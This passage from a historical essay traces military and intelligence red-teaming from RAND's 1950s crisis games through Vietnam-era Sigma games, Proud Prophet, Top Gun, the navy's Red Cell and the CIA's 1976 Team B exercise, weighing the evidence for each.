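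These examples do not yet prove when the phrase began, because later writers repeat them without exact dates or quotations from the time. Some of the people involved may never have said "red team", and a historian may have applied the phrase to them afterwards. Evidence about McNamara's teams might be in the record of the Senate investigation, in which officials had to explain how they had compared the bids. For RAND and the arms control study, a dated report that uses the words would be enough. Even then, people may have been saying "red team" for years before anyone printed it.

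The Sigma game of September 1964 is better evidence, because it has an exact date and its final report survives. Howard's timeline includes a 1982 directive in which President Reagan created a permanent "Red Team" to work out how the Soviet Union might evade arms control agreements. This American team thought like the Soviets, so "red team" now referred to the opponent, the Soviet Union and the job of finding weaknesses. The CIA's arms control staff produced a paper called "The Red Team" in January 1984.

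Howard's memories show how easily the phrase can be applied retrospectively to earlier exercises. He describes a 1986 exercise in the Californian desert, in which his unit fought American soldiers who used Soviet tactics, as his first taste of "Red Team/Blue Team operations". But he adds that the military term was OPFOR, short for opposing force. A reader who missed that remark could take his column as evidence that the army called those soldiers a red team in 1986.

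### An old pair of colours

Red probably came to mean the enemy gradually, without any one person deciding that it should. War games in Prussia, and later in the United States, had long used red and blue for the two sides. The Americans were blue in their own war plans from early in the twentieth century, and in games at Newport their opponent was probably red on the floor even when it was called Orange. After 1945, the United States' main opponent for more than forty years was the Soviet Union, which had a red flag and led a movement whose members were called Reds. Officers no longer needed a long list of colours, and red was the easiest to remember.

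The Soviet flag explains why red lasted, and perhaps why it replaced purple, better than it explains why anyone first used red for an opponent. Prussia may have supplied the original pair of colours, by way of Livermore. But nobody has produced a rule book or letter showing that the Newport players took their colours from the Prussian blocks, and the Prussians had not used red to mean the enemy. "Red team" is an American phrase from the Cold War, so its use today is not evidence that the practice came from Prussia.

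## Crisis games at RAND and the Pentagon, 1954 to 1983

In 1954, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, whose main client was the US Air Force, invented a game about the Cold War. A few players managed 19 countries between them. Each country had a simple economy with five commodities, and the players could trade, make alliances, stir up strikes, take control of countries and go to war, with or without atomic weapons. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, hoped such a game could predict the results of an American strategy. Experts would use their judgement in setting up the rules, and then, Helmer said, a player should act as "something like an analogue computer", taking in a situation and producing a decision.

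The rules set fixed losses for a hydrogen bomb attack, in a table that *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reproduces from RAND's archives. A first attack on a country destroyed half of its capital and 30 per cent of both its people and its armed forces, and put a quarter of its "effective population" on emergency service the next year. In one early trial, the American and Soviet players began by bombing each other, and a third player, who ran an invented Middle East, then occupied both countries. The last round covered about two years and also ended in atomic war.

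RAND's social scientists rejected the game as unrealistic. The only political scientist among the players complained that it allowed no real political action and that everyone could see everyone else's boards. Helmer answered that he had not aimed for detailed realism, and that the players had threatened, bribed and subverted one another throughout. The critics also doubted that rules could replace judgement at all, since the figure of 30 per cent was itself somebody's guess, and putting it in a table only obscured that. Prussian officers had made a similar complaint about dice and loss tables in the 1870s.

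Herbert Goldhamer, Hans Speier and two colleagues therefore designed a rival game. Goldhamer and Speier (1959) write in *Some Observations on Political Gaming* that the game had to include events that no government controls, because any government has to deal with them. They thought the game was useful for teaching, finding research questions, and testing a strategy before real events tested it. In 1954, Goldhamer had been more modest, writing that he was not developing a quick way to test Cold War strategies. He wanted players to have to defend their decisions aloud, and he made the game slow so that they had time to argue.

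### How the political game worked

The social scientists played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two lasted a few days each, and the last took a month of nearly full-time work. The last round had American, Soviet and Western European teams. A diplomat and two RAND specialists played the Soviet government. According to Goldhamer and Speier, all the players had spent time in the country they represented and knew many members of its ruling groups.

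The Soviet and European teams had to do what they thought the real governments would do, but the American team could try any strategy, even one that no president could have got through Congress. The designers wanted to test a wide range of American strategies against a realistic opponent, so the Soviet players served as a red team, although they were not called one.

Suppose the Soviet team wants to offer France a trade agreement without Washington finding out. It writes down the offer, dates it and lists who may know about it. It can add its reasons and what it expects to happen. A referee checks whether the Soviet government could really make such an offer, and the team can argue with the ruling. The referee then decides whether the Americans hear nothing, half the truth or something false. Each of the other teams says whether it wants to respond and when, and the referee puts the responses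 in order. Meanwhile, a separate group called "Nature" might announce a famine, an invention or the death of a prime minister. When the game ends, everyone discusses what each side did.

Lincoln Bloomfield, a former State Department official who ran similar games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described some refinements in a lecture to the Army War College, *Political Gaming* (1959). Before play began, he had each team write down its goals and how it expected the crisis to unfold, so that the players could later compare what they had written with the results. The opening scenario often consisted of invented press releases. In one MIT game, the staff produced a nightly newspaper reporting the latest imaginary events, and later added imitations of well-known columnists.

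In RAND's game, the Soviet team modernised its forces, pursued economic and cultural contacts, and avoided dramatic threats. The European governments then became unwilling to spend heavily on defence, and the players began to question NATO's whole plan for a war in Europe. A planner who expected the Soviet Union to attack or threaten could easily have missed this weakness. The French team exasperated the Americans with its changing governments and commitments. Joseph Goldsen, one of the American players, said the game also produced a very useful analysis of how the United States might share nuclear weapons with its allies.

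Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the social scientists' game. Emery thinks its realism made players feel responsible for the consequences, whereas players in the mathematicians' game could bomb without feeling anything. The players' accounts support the first claim. W. Phillips Davison, a RAND social scientist, wrote that people who had called for bold policies in the classroom usually became cautious once they had to make the decisions. But the two games also had different players, rules and purposes, and each had only a few rounds. The mathematicians may have dropped bombs because the rules made it a good move, or because they wanted to see what would happen.

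### From RAND to the Pentagon

Speier discussed the method at West Point in 1959, and Goldhamer lectured on it at the Army War College. Davison took leave from RAND to teach at MIT, where he ran a political game that Bloomfield learned of. In 1958 Bloomfield, with help from one of Davison's RAND colleagues, held a three-day game about a coup in Poland for senior scholars and officials, who played in ten teams. This link is especially well documented. The people and the procedure were the same, and papers passed from one institution to the next.

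The origin of the RAND game is less certain. Bloomfield compares political games to the "free" war game, and one of the 1955 RAND papers is called "War Games and Political Games", so the social scientists clearly had war games in mind. Goldhamer and Speier also cite the memoirs of Erich von Manstein, a German general who had started political games in Berlin around 1930, but the memoirs cannot have been the model because they came out in 1958, three years after RAND's first round. The historian Daniel Bessner, whom Emery follows, traces the idea to Karl Mannheim, who taught Speier at Heidelberg and believed that students learned politics best by immersing themselves in it.

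Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who had worked at RAND, did much to bring crisis games to senior officials in Washington. In September 1961, a month after the Berlin Wall went up, he ran games about Berlin for members of the Kennedy administration. The organisers kept adding provocations but could not get the players to start a war. The Joint War Games Agency, part of the Pentagon's Joint Staff, later ran several political-military games a year. H. R. McMaster, a retired general and historian of the Vietnam decisions, credits Colonel Lincoln, the head of West Point's social science department, with setting up the Pentagon's games on Vietnam.

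Schelling's best-known argument for games is that an analyst, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot list the things that would never occur to him. An analyst who lists an enemy's possible moves in order to prepare for them therefore needs somebody else to add what he missed, because he will probably overlook the same things when he checks the list again.

An opponent is especially good at finding moves the other side has not prepared for, because he wants to win and has his own information. Each reply creates a situation that neither side had planned, whereas a colleague who merely reads the plan can stop after pointing out a gap. But the opponent cannot list what would never occur to him either, so a red team from the same office, with the same training, may miss the same things. A surprising move may also be unlikely, but it gives the planner one more possibility to investigate.

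People at RAND disagreed about how useful crisis games were. In 1964 Schelling, Robert Levine and William Jones circulated drafts on the games' strengths and weaknesses. The blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) notes that Levine thought the exchange was still relevant enough to republish in 1991.

### The Sigma games

The Pentagon played ten games on Southeast Asia between 1962 and 1967 under the name Sigma. The first game was about Laos but soon spread to Vietnam. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) quotes the 1962 red team, which aimed "to win even though it might take years" and thought the blue team was only trying not to lose.

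The two most important games took place in 1964, while President Lyndon Johnson was deciding whether to bomb North Vietnam. Many of his advisers believed that limited bombing, with the threat of more, would persuade the North to stop supporting the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South. According to the catalogue entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, the first game ran from 6 to 9 April, had three teams of about 15 players and lasted two moves. One team played the United States and South Vietnam, another played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and the third played China.

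Bombing brought the American side political trouble as well as military disappointment. In one episode of the game, the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh flew to New York in peasant clothes and addressed the United Nations in fluent English. He showed photographs, some of them fake, of women and children killed by American bombs. An air force planner listing likely enemy responses might well have included more anti-aircraft guns, but probably not a speech at the United Nations. The game's report concluded that the strategy would need strong support from Congress and the public.

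The next game, Sigma II-64, ran from 8 to 17 September, a month after Congress had authorised Johnson to use force. Each side had a senior team that made policy and a lower-ranking one that worked out the details. The players on the American side included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser; John McCone, the head of the CIA; General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the air force. Harry Rowen, a Pentagon official, played Ho Chi Minh.

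Play began on an imaginary 12 April 1965, with American bombing already under way. Blue sent more troops and aircraft, and the umpires, known as control, ruled that its air attacks had destroyed every target on the game's original list. Red avoided a direct battle with American forces but kept sending men south, worked to undermine the South Vietnamese government, and had the Viet Cong shell American airfields. Blue mined Haiphong harbour and bombed the North's only machine-tool factory, but the infiltration continued. The North's mostly agricultural economy needed few factories, and its allies could supply what it did not make.

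Blue had started with bombing that was supposed to make a larger war unnecessary. In the later moves, communist forces overran an American battalion in Laos, and Blue considered targets in China. By the end, Blue was planning landings in North Vietnam, American troops faced a Chinese division in northern Laos, and the Blue players disagreed about using nuclear weapons against China.

In the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a recorded discussion of the games, Jacob Ganz says they had an "almost clairvoyant accuracy". One of his examples is that Sigma II-64 had marines landing at Da Nang on 26 February 1965, ten days before they actually landed. But the staff had written that landing into the scenario before play began, so it shows that they knew the Pentagon's contingency plans. The failure of the bombing is a better example, because it depended on what the red players decided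 to do.

Even that result rested partly on the opinion of control, which decided how much damage the bombs did and whether Viet Cong attacks increased afterwards. LeMay complained that the games underrated air power, and Bundy found the results too pessimistic. LeMay's complaint is weak on physical damage, since control gave Blue every target on its list. He had a better case on strategy, because he wanted a short, overwhelming campaign and, as the historian Mark Moyar points out in the Hoover discussion, the games mostly tested gradual pressure. Moyar thinks the heavy bombing of 1972, after which North Vietnam signed a peace agreement, supports the generals' view. Sigma II-64 was much stronger evidence against the policy Johnson adopted than against the one LeMay wanted.

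Moyar and another panellist, Mai Elliott, also trace the idea of gradual pressure to Schelling's writings on how a government can use limited force to send a signal. If they are right, the games he had helped to establish exposed a problem with his theory, because the red players received the signal but kept fighting.

### Why the policy did not change

Schneider and Ganz report that two of the players, McCone and Under-Secretary of State George Ball, recorded that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing. Ball asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was still considering air attacks on North Vietnam after a game had shown that they did not work. In October another official, William Bundy, circulated a 42-page paper with five options, one of which was systematic military pressure on the North. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on these papers, Bundy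 did not try to answer all of Ball's arguments. Sustained bombing of the North began in March 1965.

It is unclear whether President Johnson ever saw the results. Norman Kempster wrote in a 1985 newspaper report, *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, that the president probably did. His source was Robert Johnson, a former State Department official who had led a 1964 study of the same question. Robert Johnson had heard that people "at the highest levels" read his report, but this doesn't show that the president read about the game. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results went further than Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense. Their account is safer, since Kempster also seems to have confused some of the details. He wrote that Wheeler led the North Vietnamese side in late summer as chief of staff of the army, but Wheeler had left that job in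 July. In the September game, Wheeler played for the Americans and his successor as chief of staff played for the other side.

McMaster blames President Johnson. Johnson wanted to win the November election and then pass his domestic programme, so he looked for a middle course that would put off a choice between a large war and withdrawal. A game that showed the middle course leading to a large war was no use to him. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs Hoover's war gaming programme, suspects that the planning, including the games, served to keep the generals busy until after the election. William Bundy later called the planning effort of spring 1964 an "emotional safety valve", but he was describing the planning in general, so this is only indirect evidence about the games.

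Robert Johnson offers a less cynical reason. His committee had concluded that bombing would not save South Vietnam, but could not suggest anything that would. Policymakers were not ready to accept a negotiated settlement that would probably lead to a communist government, and Moyar adds that they expected neighbouring countries to fall next. The US Navy could give up its dash to Manila after the 1933 game at Newport because officers had another way to cross the Pacific, whereas policymakers in 1964 had no clear alternative except to accept the loss of South Vietnam.

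The next year's game came too late to affect Johnson's decision on sending troops. According to the agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report*, it began on 26 July 1965, with players below cabinet rank. Johnson had held his main meetings on the decision the week before, and he announced it on 28 July, while the officers were still playing. The senior officials' review was planned to last several hours but lasted thirty minutes, and the game's director spent three paragraphs of his report complaining about this.

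### Proud Prophet

Nearly twenty years later, the Pentagon held a much larger game, Proud Prophet, about a war with the Soviet Union. It ran for about two weeks in June 1983, when the Reagan administration was taking a hard line and some strategists thought a nuclear war could be kept limited. The best-known account is in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) by Paul Bracken, a Yale professor, who credits Schelling with the design.

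Proud Prophet differed from most crisis games in two ways. Its players used actual American war plans, whereas Sigma's designers had written a scenario that resembled them. And by Bracken's account, the secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General John Vessey, secretly took part. Both would have advised the president in a real war. Senior officials had played in Sigma too, but without the actual plans.

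The war began with conventional forces. When the Western side got into trouble, it tried a limited nuclear strike to show resolve and persuade the Soviets to stop. The Soviet team took it as an attack on its country and answered with a huge strike on the United States, and the Americans replied in kind. Bracken says that half a billion people died in the first exchanges and that at least as many would have died later from radiation and hunger. Much as in Sigma, the side that was attacked responded to the force rather than to the message it was meant to send.

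Bracken also claims that the result shocked the administration into dropping its talk of limited nuclear war and several of its riskier ideas. This is plausible, because Weinberger had the authority to change plans and would have seen the outcome himself. But the evidence is thin. Bracken mainly points out that milder language followed the game. Establishing the claim would take an order or memorandum that changed a plan and cited the game as the reason. The Pentagon has released its own report on the game only with large parts blacked out.

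The timing makes it harder to credit Proud Prophet with the government's caution. Reagan had said in a radio address in April 1982, more than a year before the game, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Other events in 1983 could also have made his government more careful, including the Soviet downing of a Korean airliner in September and fears that autumn that Moscow had mistaken a NATO exercise, Able Archer, for preparations for war. NATO was still rehearsing a nuclear release in that exercise, five months after Proud Prophet. The game may have mattered to the people who played it, but nobody has yet identified a decision it changed.

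### Reluctance to use nuclear weapons

Proud Prophet's ending was unusual. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied the records of 26 political-military games played by diplomats, officers and strategists from 1958 to 1972. Emery reports that the players used nuclear weapons in only two of them. They held back even against countries without nuclear weapons, and even when a nuclear strike would have helped them on the battlefield. Experienced officials were more reluctant than other players.

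Pauly found that players seldom said that using nuclear weapons would be immoral. They talked about retaliation, whether a strike would achieve anything, and what allies and colleagues would think of them. Emery suspects that moral feelings still influenced the players, but that the professional language of strategy left no room to express them. This is possible but hard to test, because players might have said the same things if they had no such feelings.

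Proud Prophet is also hard to reconcile with Emery's view that realism produces restraint. It had real plans and real decision-makers, and it ended in catastrophe. Perhaps the plans explain the difference. RAND's American team could choose any strategy, including a cautious one, while the 1983 players were testing a strategy that called for nuclear strikes. Players can learn from a game where a plan leads if people follow it, but not whether a president would.

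### Objections and replies

Games like these are hard to repeat. *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (Shubik and Brewer, 1971) reports the objection that free-form games are unscientific because nobody can replicate them. The same players would remember the first game, and with new players, any change in the result might come from the players themselves. A single game like Proud Prophet therefore shows that a limited strike could lead to a general war, but not how likely that would be.

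RAND's social scientists had a partial answer from the start, since their referee could return to an earlier move and try a different one. Shubik and Brewer proposed a computer game for one player, with looser rules than a rigid game. In *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, Niblack and Kanter (1990) designed a crisis game that they could record and then rerun with one change. Supporters of Sigma point out that game after game led to much the same conclusion, with different players and scenarios. This is some evidence for the conclusion, but the games were not independent, because one agency ran them all. If its experts were wrong about bombing, they could have made the same mistake every time.

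Players also know that nobody will die. This could make them reckless, as it may have made RAND's mathematicians, but they could also be too careful because the colleagues watching them will remember a foolish decision. Bloomfield was astonished to see grown men neglect their families for an imaginary crisis, and Pauly cites a survey in which about fifty of 77 participants in MIT games described their emotional involvement as "extreme" or "intense". Barringer and Whaley (1965) asked MIT's players to rate the method for various uses, but the ratings show only what players thought of games, which may have little to do with how they would act in a real crisis.

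A better test would be to compare games with real crises, as Averch and Lavin (1964) did for three RAND games in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, which looked at how violence escalated in each setting. Three games are too few to settle the matter, and there has been no nuclear war to compare them with. Presidents have also rarely taken part. The National Security Archive (2024) describes an exercise in October 1977 in which Jimmy Carter dialled into a conference about a simulated missile attack and may have ordered retaliation. It was the first such exercise to include a president, but it was meant to teach him the procedure, so it is weak evidence of what he would have chosen to do in a real attack.

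Bloomfield himself raised the most serious problem for a red team when he warned that "culture-bound Americans" might not react as foreign leaders would, however well they acted. RAND responded by choosing players who knew the country well, as Ulrich Liss had known the French army when he played its commander for the German staff in 1940. Such experts were harder to find for Vietnam. RAND researchers interviewed about 145 prisoners and defectors to learn why the Viet Cong fought, and concluded that they were highly motivated and saw the Americans as new colonialists. Schneider thinks this work influenced some of the officials who played red. It cannot have influenced the April game much, because Elliott says the researchers presented their findings only after the events of August 1964.

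The red players were nevertheless right about Hanoi. According to Elliott, Ho Chi Minh did not expect to defeat the United States in battle and told his people to keep fighting until the Americans grew tired and left. The red team of 1962 had described nearly the same strategy. But people remember Sigma because it was right, so a historian who wanted to know how often such teams guessed correctly would also have to check the Pentagon's other games of those years, including those about crises that never happened.

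## Professional opponents and rival analysts, 1969 to 1991

Most people who played the enemy in earlier games were students, diplomats or staff officers who returned to their own work afterwards. In 1969 the American armed forces began to make playing the enemy a full-time job. The navy's fighter pilots were the first to get such opponents, because the navy was unhappy with their results over North Vietnam.

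### The navy's fighter school

From 1965 to 1968, American pilots shot down 118 of North Vietnam's Soviet-built MiG fighters and lost 55 aircraft to them, a ratio of about two to one. The US Air Force's ratio in the last part of the Korean War had been nearly 14 to one. In 1968 the navy asked Captain Frank Ault to find out what had gone wrong. Much of his report concerned missiles, but *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020) points to a short part on training. Ault found that crews of the F-4 Phantom, the main American fighter, had hardly learned to fight other fighters. The Phantom's designers had meant it to intercept bombers, and the smaller MiG-17 could turn more tightly.

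The Navy Fighter Weapons School, better known as Top Gun, took its first class in March 1969, in a trailer behind a hangar near San Diego, according to Historic Wings (2013). The instructors, many of them combat veterans, flew small jets such as the A-4 Skyhawk, which handled much like a MiG. A student who followed a Skyhawk into a slow, turning fight would probably lose, as he would have against a MiG-17. After landing, the instructor went through the fight with him move by move. Graduates then taught their own squadrons, and by mid-1972 more than 200 naval aviators had taken the course.

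In the last 13 months before the United States stopped bombing North Vietnam in 1968, navy pilots shot down nine MiGs and lost six aircraft. In the 13 months from January 1972, navy Phantoms shot down 24 MiGs and lost two. The air force, which had kept its old training, shot down 48 and lost 24 in the same period.

This is better evidence than most exercises in this history provide, because two services flew the same type of fighter against the same enemy at the same time. But the services differed in more than training. The navy had a better version of the heat-seeking Sidewinder missile, which scored 23 kills in 50 firings, while the air force's newest version scored four in 31 attempts. The navy's ships also used radar to warn its pilots of approaching MiGs. When the air force opened its own warning centre in late July 1972, its kill ratio rose to almost four to one, although it had no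 equivalent of Top Gun. Navy pilots were also more experienced, since they returned for several cruises. The air force sent nobody back for a second tour until everyone had done one, and by June 1968 its fighter pilots over the North averaged 240 hours in their type of aircraft, down from more than 500.

Some of these causes are hard to separate from the school's teaching. Top Gun's instructors told students to use the Sidewinder instead of the unreliable radar-guided Sparrow, and navy crews scored 23 of their 24 kills with the Sidewinder. Angevine thinks training made the main difference, and air force crews interviewed after the war thought so too. Training probably did help a great deal, but the 12-to-one ratio is a poor measure of how much, because two more losses would have cut it to six to one. Comparing Top Gun graduates with other navy pilots, who had the same missiles and radar,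 would be a better measure.

### Red Flag and the army's desert regiment

The air force formed its first "aggressor" squadron at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in October 1972, too late for Vietnam. Its pilots flew T-38 trainers, which resembled the MiG-21 in size and performance. In 1975 a group of middle-ranking officers used the squadron to start Red Flag, a series of large exercises. Research had shown that most combat losses came in a pilot's first ten missions, so the officers wanted pilots to fly those ten in training. They tracked the fights with instruments already on the Nellis test range, so crews did not have to rely on memory to work out who had shot whom.

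The army copied the idea for ground combat. General Paul Gorman, who did much to bring about the National Training Center in the Californian desert, cited Top Gun's results. The centre opened in the early 1980s. Its opposing force was a permanent American unit that played a Soviet motor rifle regiment, using Soviet tactics and American vehicles altered to look Soviet. Lasers and sensors on soldiers and vehicles registered hits at once, so nobody had to guess who would have died. Observers followed the visiting unit and reviewed each battle with its officers afterwards, using the electronic record to settle disputes.

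Visiting units usually lost. The opposing force fought over the same ground month after month and knew it well, an advantage that an invading Soviet regiment would not have had, so the losses did not prove that such a regiment would have beaten the visitors. The army accepted this advantage because the centre's purpose was to show each unit its own mistakes, and a strong opponent exposed more of them.

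### The Soviet side at Newport

Rosenberg says that when students or visiting admirals played both sides at the Naval War College, they often cared more about beating each other than about fighting as the enemy would. In April 1976 naval intelligence sent a small team to Newport to play the Soviet side permanently. The team grew from a captain, a more junior officer and a civilian analyst to seven officers and two analysts by 1984. The schedule for 1986–87 listed more than 50 games, many of them for fleet commanders who wanted to test their plans.

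The team imitated Soviet decisions as well as Soviet ships. Before a game, it studied Soviet exercises, intelligence estimates and published military writing, then entered the Soviet forces into the college's computers, which calculated the results of combat. If an American player did something unexpected, the team looked for evidence of how a Soviet commander would respond. When there was no time, it relied on its own judgement, and its members worried that admirals would mistake a guess for Soviet doctrine.

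Other limits made the Soviets weaker than they should have been. The team could not always act on its best intelligence, because a well-informed move might reveal a secret source. It had fewer computer terminals than the American side, so it could not show Soviet air attacks at full scale. Soviet planners attached great importance to the first strike, but many of the smaller games began after it, with an American fleet still fit to fight. The college later ran games about the first strike itself.

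Because the opposing team was permanent, players who returned to Newport also learned its habits and, as Rosenberg puts it, became good at "playing the gamers, rather than the game". He suggested that the team should sometimes play what the Soviets could do instead of what they would probably do. This would also have guarded against errors in the intelligence. According to Seapower's *Gaming to Win and Learn at Sea Air Space*, American naval leaders thought from the late 1940s to the late 1970s that Soviet submarines were mainly meant to attack NATO's supply routes. A team that followed that belief would have had the fleet practice for years against the wrong plan.

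### Breaking into naval bases

The navy's Red Cell staged attacks on real bases to test whether terrorists could get into them. Vice Admiral James Lyons set it up in 1984, after the bombing of the US Marines' barracks in Beirut. Commander Richard Marcinko, who had founded the commando unit SEAL Team Six, led Red Cell and brought several of that team's men with him. The CIA's Red Cell, founded after the attacks of September 11, 2001, is unrelated.

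The team used false papers, cut fences, took hostages and left dummy bombs, and it filmed much of this so that base commanders could not deny it. In his 1992 memoir, *Rogue Warrior*, Marcinko describes getting into one base after another, reaching nuclear submarines and planting a device near the president's aircraft. He had good reason to make the stories impressive, and because the book recounts successes, it does not show how often guards stopped his men. But each break-in that did happen was a real failure of security.

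Base officers complained that the team humiliated people and ignored the agreed rules. Marcinko's supporters answered that terrorists would not follow rules either. That is a reasonable defence of climbing a fence at an unexpected hour, but not of hurting people. A civilian security official at a weapons station in Seal Beach, California, sued, saying that members of the team had seized him during an exercise in 1986 and beaten him while they held him. In 1990 a federal court convicted Marcinko of conspiring to defraud the government over a purchase of grenades, and he went to prison. He called the prosecution revenge by admirals he had embarrassed. The team's conduct gave commanders a reason to discuss Marcinko instead of the security of their bases.

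### Israel's devil's advocate

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise on 6 October 1973, although Israeli intelligence officers had watched their troops gather. Israeli military intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike Israeli airfields, and had explained the build-up as an exercise. According to The Jerusalem Post, an official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, found that Israel's leaders had received only this assessment. Military intelligence then set up a review department to argue against its own conclusions.

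Israelis call the department *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely". Its English nickname, "devil's advocate", comes from the Catholic office that Pope Sixtus V established in 1587. Pope John Paul II largely stripped the office of its adversarial role in 1983. *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate"), an article in the Israeli army's journal, gives a span of nearly 400 years, which fits these dates better than a medieval origin would.

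Kuperwasser (2007), a former senior officer of the service, says in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* that the department employs experienced officers whom the analysts respect, and that its papers go to political leaders as well as to the head of military intelligence. Both arrangements matter, because a service can easily ignore a critic who is junior or who reports only to the people he criticises. But leaders also know that the department's job is to disagree, so they may discount a warning that its officers sincerely believe. Psychologists have since tested whether assigned dissent works as well as sincere dissent. The department existed when Hamas surprised Israel on 7 October 2023, so it does not guarantee that Israel will avoid surprise, though nobody can count the smaller errors it may have prevented.

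### Team B

The CIA brought in outsiders temporarily for its 1976 exercise. Every year the American intelligence agencies wrote a joint estimate of Soviet nuclear forces, and this estimate could affect tens of billions of dollars in defence spending. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of business executives, retired officers and other public figures, thought the estimates understated the Soviet threat. It proposed that outsiders study the same secret data. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put the board off in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

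The three outside groups were all called B Teams, and the agencies' own analysts became the A Team. One B Team studied Soviet air defences and another studied Soviet missile accuracy. The third, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, studied Soviet objectives. People now use "Team B" to mean Pipes's group.

Pipes's group accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans would in their place. The navy had sent its intelligence team to Newport in the same year to correct the same fault. American officials generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so analysts assumed that the Soviet Union built missiles to deter an attack. According to the excerpts in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), Team B concluded that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, wanted superiority in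 every kind of force, and treated arms control as another way to compete. It warned that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

The two sides met at CIA headquarters on 5 November. According to Pipes's *Team B* (1986), the agencies sent junior analysts to debate generals, ambassadors and professors, and one analyst could not answer the first question and sat with his mouth open. Pipes says that a month later the A Team presented an estimate that agreed with his group "in all essential points". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) disputes that the change was so large, and rejects a newspaper's statement that Team B had turned the estimate around "180 degrees".

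In a chapter of the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, Raymond Garthoff later compared Team B's claims with the evidence. He was not neutral, because he had worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA and helped negotiate arms control. But many of his comparisons rest on things that people could eventually count.

| Team B's judgement in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | It had 235 |
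| It would field a mobile system against ballistic missiles | It did not |
| Its newest large missiles were highly accurate | They were less accurate than Team B thought; the CIA made the same mistake from 1977 to 1980 |
| The civilian economy would not restrain its strategic forces | Its leaders had just cut back the rate of military spending and did not raise it for nine years |
| Within ten years it might feel strong enough to challenge the West directly | By then Mikhail Gorbachev was calling for radical disarmament |

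The agencies had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without listening for them, and Team B treated this lack of evidence as ominous. Evidence of such a system would also have been alarming, so almost no finding could have counted against Team B's argument.

It is harder to establish what Soviet leaders believed than how many bombers they built. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes a Pentagon contractor's 1995 study, based on interviews with former Soviet officers and officials. The interviewees said that a 1968 Defence Ministry study had shown that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first, and that nobody in the leadership believed the official doctrine that the country would survive one. Yet the leaders went on preparing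 to fight such a war. Team B had read the preparations correctly but was wrong about the beliefs behind them. The interviewees had a motive to make their old government look sensible, but they were in a position to know what its leaders believed.

### The defenders' reply

Team B's defenders have a good case when they point to the agencies' own mistakes. The 1964 estimate predicted 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but the real number was 1,371. Senator Malcolm Wallop complained that as the Soviet force grew, the agencies kept explaining why it would soon stop growing. He also objected that the Senate committee had judged both teams' procedures without asking which team was right. But a panel of hawks might not have done much better in 1964, since even the US Air Force, which usually gave the highest figures, predicted only 600 to 900.

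Pipes wrote that when he joined the National Security Council staff in 1981, he found the new estimates better in every respect. But the warhead estimates, at least, were worse, and Garthoff reports that from 1978 to 1985 even the lowest figure in each year's range was higher than the number the Soviet Union had deployed. He does not blame Team B, because he thinks it had little direct effect on the estimates.

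Some people in the CIA thought Team B had a point about method. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a comment in the agency's files, calls the charge of constant underestimation "far too simplistic" but finds the central complaint "close to the mark", because the agencies had put too little effort into understanding how Russians thought.

### How the members were chosen

The CIA gave Pipes a list of candidates, mostly military officers and defence scientists. He chose two of them and proposed nine others, of whom the agency approved seven. One was Daniel Graham, the former head of a Pentagon intelligence agency that had long considered Soviet intentions more threatening than the CIA did. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that Pipes also hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, who later joined.

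Pipes explained that he had looked beyond technical specialists for his team because he believed Soviet leaders did not separate nuclear weapons from conventional ones, or military aims from political ones. His team then reported much the same thing as a finding. The members argued, and at one point nearly wrote separate majority and minority statements, but nobody was assigned to defend the view that Moscow mainly wanted to deter an attack.

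The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that this was unsurprising, since the board wanted to know why earlier estimates were wrong and had to ask people who disagreed with them. He added that anyone who dislikes a panel's findings will call the panel biased. Pipes had asked officials whether he should judge between the two views or argue for one, and they told him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the estimate.

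Moynihan's argument justifies hiring an advocate, but Team B's conclusions reached the newspapers as though they were an estimate of what was likely, rather than an advocate's case. Senator Gary Hart similarly objected that the president needs to know what an enemy will probably do as well as the worst it might do. Rosenberg's team at Newport also had to choose between what the Soviets could do and what they would do in a game, but a mistaken guess in Washington had higher stakes because it could affect the defence budget.

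The two technical B Teams offer a rough comparison, since they had the same sponsors and the same access to secrets. The Senate committee praised them for a real exchange with the agencies' analysts. Their questions were narrower, which must have made agreement easier, so the choice of members cannot explain all of the difference. Garthoff thought the 1976 exercise had needed a more imaginative "Team C". If Bush had given the same files to a second group, chosen because its members doubted the Soviet threat, he could have seen which of Team B's conclusions came from the evidence rather than from the people he had picked.

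## Tiger teams and red teams in computing, from the 1960s to today

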